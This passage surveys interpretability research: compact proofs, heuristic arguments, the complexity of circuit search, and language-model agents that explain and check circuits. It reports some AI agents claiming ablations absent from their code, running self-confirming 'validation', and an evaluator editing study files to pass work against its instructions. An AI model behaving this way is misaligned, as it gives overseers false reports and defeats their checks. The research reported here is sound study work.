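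A proof here has two parts. The first is a program that computes a figure from the model's weights. The second is a mathematical argument that this figure can never exceed the true accuracy. The team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Some of their results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
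| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about some parts, after regrouping terms | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the list is 50, 7, 21, 30. If the model gets 50, 7, 7, 30 and 50, 21, 21, 30 right, along with a few similar lists, then a mixture of 7 and 21 can't cause an error either. This cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

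Shorter proofs have to treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each, so the bound they prove can be far too low. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score in case A and 0 in case B, while another adds 0 in case A and 10 in case B. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0, because it combines case B for the first part with case A for the second. Regrouping moves whatever depends on the case from the second part into the first before taking any minimum. In the experiment, this doubled the proven accuracy for proofs of the same length.

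Lawrence Chan worked on both causal scrubbing and the proof-based approach, which differ in how they treat the unexplained parts of a model. Scrubbing fills them with random values, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst possible values, so errors can't cancel out and make a false hypothesis look good. If the explanation is mistaken, the bound is still valid but loose.

This also gives a way to grade explanations, since a better one should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound. When Gross and colleagues used proofs that reduce the head's attention to a single direction, they got tighter bounds for models in which this simplification was more accurate. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the idea to compare rival accounts of how small networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. Its own account gave tighter bounds from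 more compact proofs than earlier accounts did. Length and tightness have to be judged together, because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound but explains nothing. Neither measures whether a person would learn something from the explanation, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no really new insights.

The obstacle to larger models is what the team calls compounding structureless errors. Any simplification leaves small discrepancies that look like noise. These mostly don't reinforce one another in a real network, but a proof must assume they do unless there is a short argument for why they don't. When the team separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores in a one-layer model, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the bound useless. In a deeper model, a worst case that tripled the error at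 every layer would multiply it by 59,049 over ten layers.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build, in principle, a compact proof for a larger model from a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that spans several layers. The error again passes from layer to layer. Part of it arises when several features act on the same MLP neuron, because the proof tracks each feature separately. The paper uses this part to measure how strongly features interact, and the measure could be useful even without a complete proof.

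### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to avoid having to assume the worst case. If a hundred unrelated errors each have a size of 1, they could add up to 100, but their sum will typically be around 10. A proof must allow for a sum of 100 unless that can be ruled out. A heuristic argument gives an estimate of 10, which is revised if someone points out that the errors are related. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposed looking for a general method for making such arguments and noted that no formal framework for them existed.

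In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the goal is to predict a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as someone could by running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. Using the structure would matter most for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

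ARC wants these estimates to be based on arguments, not on extrapolation from samples. Suppose an estimator has no information about a network's structure except a crude argument that its average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of about 1. ARC's estimator should account for those hundred inputs without changing its estimate for the others, because it has no argument that the others behave the same way.

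The reasons would be written in a formal language and could be as large and as hard for people to understand as the network itself. An "explanation" could also state the average without explaining it. ARC addresses this by requiring that the same explanation help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The first strong results are for untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. Its method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. The method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run. It sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples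 require.

The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. It assumes that activations follow a bell curve and then corrects for the simplest deviations, but training can make some complicated deviations important too. ARC hopes that "advice", updated at every training step, could identify which ones to track. Finding that advice would be much of the work of explaining the network, so the results on random weights are only weak evidence that the approach will work. A heuristic estimate also lacks a proof's guarantee, and can be badly wrong if it leaves out an important relationship that nobody has noticed.

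### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Most of these methods assess a circuit or explanation that someone has already proposed. Even that can take a lot of computation, and for causal scrubbing the amount grows exponentially. Finding the best circuit is a separate problem. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers in total, which form about 9 × 10⁴⁶ possible subsets, too many for any search to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could find the best circuit without trying every subset.

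Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs, with single neurons as the parts, and showed that most versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case. Even for one known input, deciding whether some circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output is NP-complete. Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem harder still. The problem remains intractable if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, or if the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results for finding the fewest neurons that must be ablated or patched to change an output.

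The problem becomes tractable if researchers accept a weaker kind of minimality. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, "x₁ and x₂ differ", the same again, and a constant 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1, which always works out to x₂. Several circuits give the same output:

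| Kind of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Smallest | No other circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

The second circuit seems to have no unnecessary parts, but parts 2 and 3 can be removed together because part 1 performs the whole task alone. The third and fourth circuits share no parts, so even subset-minimal circuits can be completely different explanations of the same network.

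Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes few tests. If a researcher removes the parts in a fixed order, the circuit works at the start and fails at the end, so at some step a single removal breaks it. The researcher can find such a step by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, which takes about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. However, the resulting circuit may be the whole network, as the first row of the table shows.

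Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain ACDC's mixed record. ACDC runs too quickly to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can be useful, but they can contain superfluous edges and may fail on inputs that weren't used in the search.

Greedy searches like ACDC do better if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues proved that a single greedy pass then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. With the usual scores, however, adding parts can make a circuit less faithful. In the IOI study, for example, the naive 13-head circuit was more faithful than the full 26-head circuit. Hadad and colleagues' own criterion prevents added parts from making a faithful circuit unfaithful under certain conditions, because it tests the circuit against every replacement value in a region.

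Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each of certain small groups of parts. Finding these groups sets a minimum size for any working circuit, which shows how much larger than the smallest a given circuit could be. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit of that minimum size.

Worst-case results don't rule out success on the networks people actually train, whose structure might make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, citing the unfaithful and inconsistent circuits that existing methods return. Those failures could equally come from poor scores or unsuitable ablations, so they are weak evidence that the search itself is hard. Researchers can also get around some of the hardness in practice by translating several of the problems, when they concern known inputs, into a standard logic problem that has fast solvers. And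 a researcher who wants to understand a behaviour can usually tolerate a circuit with a few unnecessary edges.

One of the easy problems comes closer than the rest to identifying what a neuron represents. An efficient algorithm can find every neuron that is active on all the inputs in one set and inactive on all those in another, such as pictures with and without a dog. But someone has to supply the two sets, and a neuron that meets these conditions may be responding to another difference between the sets, such as the presence of grass.

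## Language-model agents that write and test explanations

Distinguishing a neuron that responds to dogs from one that responds to grass requires well-chosen inputs. The search algorithms don't choose these inputs, so people have to. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to automate this work with agents, meaning language models that can run code or call tools and use the results to choose what to try next.

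### Functions with known answers

The approach began at MIT. *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, from MIT CSAIL, describes an agent, presented in December 2023, that could feed inputs to a function and see the outputs but couldn't look inside. One function imitated a neuron that responds to words about ground transportation. An agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice that "car" gets the strongest response, and then try planes and boats to see how far the category extends.

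To grade such agents, the MIT team built FIND (function interpretation and description), a set of mathematical functions, text operations and imitation neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. A program could compare the outputs of an explanation written as code with the function's own, while another language model judged explanations written in English. The agents beat earlier labelling methods but still failed to describe almost half the functions accurately. They usually got the general behaviour right but missed irregular regions where they had tried few inputs. Giving them relevant inputs to start from helped significantly.

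MAIA, a multimodal agent that followed in 2024, applied the idea to real vision models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes such agents as probing neurons by generating and editing images. For example, such an agent could remove the dog from a picture and leave the grass.

### The loop in HYVE

A circuit is harder to explain than a single neuron, because the explanation has to cover each component and how they produce the behaviour together. Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) for circuits that a search has already located. HYVE receives the list of components and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It takes one component at a time:

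1. **Observe.** The agent plans a measurement, such as the component's attention pattern, writes Python code to make it, runs the code and summarises the result.
2. **Hypothesise.** It writes a short claim about what the component does.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, such as an ablation or an interchange intervention, and states which results would support or refute the claim. Then it writes the code, runs it and gives a verdict.
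4. **Revise.** If the verdict is negative, it returns to step 2 with the refuted claim added to its notes.

The agent has five attempts at each stage to get its code working, and it can try three hypotheses per component. If all three fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. At the end, it gives each component one of five role labels and a short description, and summarizes the task the whole circuit performs.

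One of the test circuits computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c x a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HYVE found that the first MLP layer's output had a different size on "x" than on other tokens, and proposed that the layer flags each "x". It planned to patch the layer's output from an "x" to another token and vice versa, and predicted that the model's outputs would change as if the token itself had changed. This plan tested the whole hypothesis, which was correct.

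The next component in the circuit is an attention head. It attends evenly to all the tokens so far and averages their flags, which for "c x a" gives (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3. The agent claimed that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens, but a head that attended only to those would average only 1s. The agent planned to test its claim by ablating the head and seeing how the model's fractions changed. This test was too weak to catch the error, because the fractions should change whether the head attends evenly or mainly to "x" tokens.

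### Scores on 84 circuits

Khan and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 of the small transformers in InterpBench, which contain known circuits. They traced each of the circuits' 163 components back to the part of the program it implements and wrote a reference description for each by hand. They left out the two IOI models because an agent might remember the answer. The circuits are small, averaging about two components.

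| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 76% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 83% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 80% | 93% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| API cost per circuit | $0.40 | $1.76 | $0.92 | – |

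The label scores are less impressive than they look, because "mapper" is the right label for 72 of the 163 components, and an agent that gave every component that label would score 44%. Qwen got two-thirds of the labels right but wrote mostly poor descriptions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both graded the descriptions, and the lower grade was used for each. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human grades.

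The models made more mistakes in testing hypotheses than in writing them. For 16 of 17 sampled components, each of the three commercial models wrote a first hypothesis that followed fully from its observations. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans more often tested only part of the claim. Typical coding errors were arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and token positions shifted by the extra token at the start of a text. The human graders agreed much less about the soundness of plans than about the descriptions, so small differences in the row for plan soundness mean little.

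It is less clear how much the testing improves the answers. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step and kept the first hypothesis, Gemini's task score fell from 83% to 69% and Claude's from 75% to 65%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%. Each model therefore earned most of its score by observing and forming a good first hypothesis.

Comparing HYVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, shows the same problem more clearly. Claude Code used the same Claude model and material but had no set procedure. It described the task correctly for 77% of 31 circuits, the same rate as HYVE, but explained the components less well. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the model. A correct task description is therefore very weak evidence that an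 agent has tested anything.

### Addition in Llama-3-8B

To try HYVE on a naturally trained model, Khan and colleagues chose a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The original study of the circuit didn't specify what each component does, so they used their own interventions to work out reference descriptions for ten of them. They deliberately included four components that make little difference when removed. Some of these look important under the logit lens, a tool that reads an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final output.

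Of ten components, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and got two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best task score on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often treated a component whose output resembled the answer as one that helped produce it. Ten components are too few to establish which model is better, but Gemini's result is a good reason not to rely on a score from tiny circuits.

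### Rediscovering published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could reach the same explanations as human researchers. It used six published circuits, including IOI in two models, Greater-Than, and a 64-head circuit that LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and use the logit lens on prompts it wrote itself. In each round it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched.

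The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. For comparison, the team gave the same model a fixed set of results from ten prompts and asked for an explanation in a single response. Both systems came fairly close to the published accounts, and the agent was not consistently better.

The agent's experiments were often sensible. To test whether an IOI head deals only with giving, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also replaced the people with companies. The agent can follow up on results like these and the one-shot prompt can't, but comparing their final descriptions doesn't measure this advantage.

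The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from work on IOI sentences and may still hold there, but it describes the head poorly in general. Using 500 examples, the team also checked the 40 heads in the box circuit that supposedly fetch the right object, and some didn't clearly do so.

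### Memory or evidence

A more awkward problem is that Claude Opus 4.1 had already memorized the IOI circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked about it without providing experimental results, the model correctly listed the three main name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the induction heads. It also classified two heads as duplicate-token heads, which the published study does not. GPT-5, the judge, had memorized parts of the study too.

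Claude's knowledge of the published explanations would have been easy to miss. While analysing the heads, it never mentioned that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its explanations didn't perfectly match the published ones. For the box task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without running an experiment, so a circuit can be easy to guess even if the model hasn't memorised it.

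To see how much the experiments mattered, the team replaced part of the evidence for IOI with noise. They shuffled each tool's results and mixed them with the real ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The explanations got much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so neither the agent nor the one-shot system was simply reproducing the paper's explanation from memory. Noise below that level had little effect, which is harder to interpret. If a head gives one name 0.8 of its attention, that name still gets at least 0.4 at α = 0.5, and a careful reader could find the pattern across several prompts. But a model that had memorized the answer would also do well at that noise level.

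### Scoring groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that uses neither published explanations nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's shouldn't change the model's output much. They swapped the weights that control where a head attends, and separately those that control what it copies. The distance between two heads is

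distance = ½ × (output change after the first swap + output change after the second)

They measured the output change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which, like KL divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. They then scored how well each head fits its group:

fit = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the fit is 0.5. A negative value means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average fit for five circuits, with the best run in brackets:

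| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

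The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, which suggests that the score measures something real. On every circuit except IOI in Pythia, higher-scoring groupings also tended to match the published ones more closely. The agent's best run outscored the published groups on three circuits. It may have found better groups, but the team produced fifteen groupings per circuit, so the best one may also have scored well by chance.

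The score doesn't assess the explanations, and a group can contain exactly the right heads but have a false description. The score also covers only attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Whether more testing gives better labels

Work on single features also raises doubts about how much the extra experiments add. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing hypotheses about features in Gemma-2 2B. They compared this agent with Delphi, a widely used program that labels a feature in one pass from texts that activate it. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6%, Delphi 83.8% and human experts 67.6%.

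These scores mostly measure how well a language model can use a label to predict where the feature is active, and a careful label can be harder to use. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one test, while a person's label for the same feature, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's because those scored well. In one run, the agent rephrased a label 45 times for a 2% improvement and did not investigate further. It also seldom used its tool for changing a feature's activation, since finding out how a feature affects the output doesn't raise the score.

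The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The dictionary in the study has about 16,000 features for a single layer, so labelling them all with the agent would cost roughly $6,000 to $28,000.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report much better results from repeated testing, but their figures are not good evidence that revised labels are better. Their agent, InterpAgent, writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, checks the activations, and revises the label up to four times. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, the original label competes with up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

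Individual cases are more persuasive. The first label for one feature was knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent tested the feature and found that it responds to informal French in texts on those subjects.

### Reading attribution graphs

People normally label and group the features of an attribution graph by hand. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* automates both tasks with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups.

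The main test used 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about US states and half about countries. For 97 of them, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". It missed the relevant features for two of the other three, and the graph for the third contained none. Switching off the recovered groups made Gemma-2 2B less likely to give the right answer, and doubling their activation made it more likely. These interventions matter because GPT-5 mini saw the prompt and could have predicted a "Texas" group just from the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

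The researchers also compared the pipeline's feature groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. They gave a language model a group's description and asked it which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. The model chose correctly 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for groups the pipeline made when sorting 50 features. This test favours the pipeline, because it forms groups from feature descriptions, while people also use the prompt's context and the surrounding features. When the model instead had to recognise texts that activate a group, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group.

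Annotating a graph costs about $0.05 if it has 40–80 features and $0.60 if it has about 585, compared with one to two hours of a researcher's time. At that price, the team could annotate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 picked ten for people to read, and two were interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained features for rivers although the sentence hadn't mentioned water. The model may already have been planning to name a river.

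The pipeline ignores the graph's edges and the layer and position of each feature. It also did badly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group MLP neurons by what they do in the graph. For each neuron, they calculate how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each possible next token. Two neurons belong together if both profiles are similar:

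similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

If two neurons respond to the same tokens (0.9) but have different effects (0.1), their combined similarity is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Negative similarities count as zero, so neurons that push the answer in opposite directions aren't grouped together.

One language model then writes a description of each group, and another uses it to predict the group's profile. For eight groups in Llama 3.1 8B's circuit for state capitals, descriptions from people and from models predicted the input profiles about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. For the output profiles, the models' descriptions did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. The pipeline needs almost no human help, though someone has to choose the number of groups. A high correlation means that a description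 fits the calculated effects, which are gradient estimates and can be wrong.

*Circuit Oracle* uses a team of agents to answer a user's question, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?", by following edges through the attribution graph. Written instructions and a few tools, such as one for changing a feature's activation, adapt the system to each task without retraining. Its developers tested it on detecting spurious features, drawing out knowledge that a model had learned to conceal, and getting past a model's safeguards. On all three tasks, it matched or beat specialized methods that don't use the graph. This comparison is close to the practical standard that Shlegeris wanted for explanations. The results are better evidence that the graphs are useful than that the agents' account of any particular mechanism is correct.

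### Agents that check the research

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test the conclusions. Tan argued that agents could already run such experiments, and that the bottleneck was now reviewing and trusting their work. Some agents claimed to have done ablation studies that weren't in their code. In an IOI-style study, the agent's "validation" only checked whether each node was in the agent's own list. Tan argued that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation.

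Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluator on Claude Code that reads a study's plan and report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings hold for new inputs or models. They tried it on 30 interpretability studies: ten replications by agents, ten open-ended projects by agents and ten repositories written by people.

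The evaluator agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checklist items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that people found, and flagged 51 more. When it didn't run any code, agreement fell to about 45%. In a replication of the IOI study, it noticed that the agent had written that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, it found that removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts, while the human reviewer had noted only that the choice of circuit wasn't well justified.

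Some of the 51 extra failures concern redundant code rather than scientific errors, because the evaluator interpreted that checklist item more strictly than people did. Bai and colleagues also ran the evaluator three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, while only one person, one of the paper's authors, reviewed each study. People still caught problems the evaluator missed, such as a reported average that came from only one of several tasks.

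Human reviewers took 2.2 hours per review on average. The evaluator usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's study and about an hour to review a human's, so it could at least do the first check of whether the code runs and produces the reported numbers.

But the evaluator needs supervision too. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. The evaluator also sometimes altered code it was supposed to rerun exactly. Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to evaluate an evaluator like this, and that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

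### Newer models and what the laboratories report

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models will probably write code that fails less often, and failing code was GPT-5.4's main weakness in HYVE. More reliable code alone won't help if the test is too weak to separate two hypotheses, or if a good guess scores as high as a tested explanation.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results. The project measured success on public benchmarks, which Chen and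 colleagues contrast with work in which an agent's mistakes could get past a human judge. Explaining a circuit in an ordinary language model is much closer to the second kind of work, because there is no known correct explanation to check the agent's answer against.

Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards uses that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months. These include monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke a rule, which is a narrower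 question than how a whole circuit works. An agent investigating a new incident can't have memorised the answer, but its developers also have no published explanation to compare its answer with.
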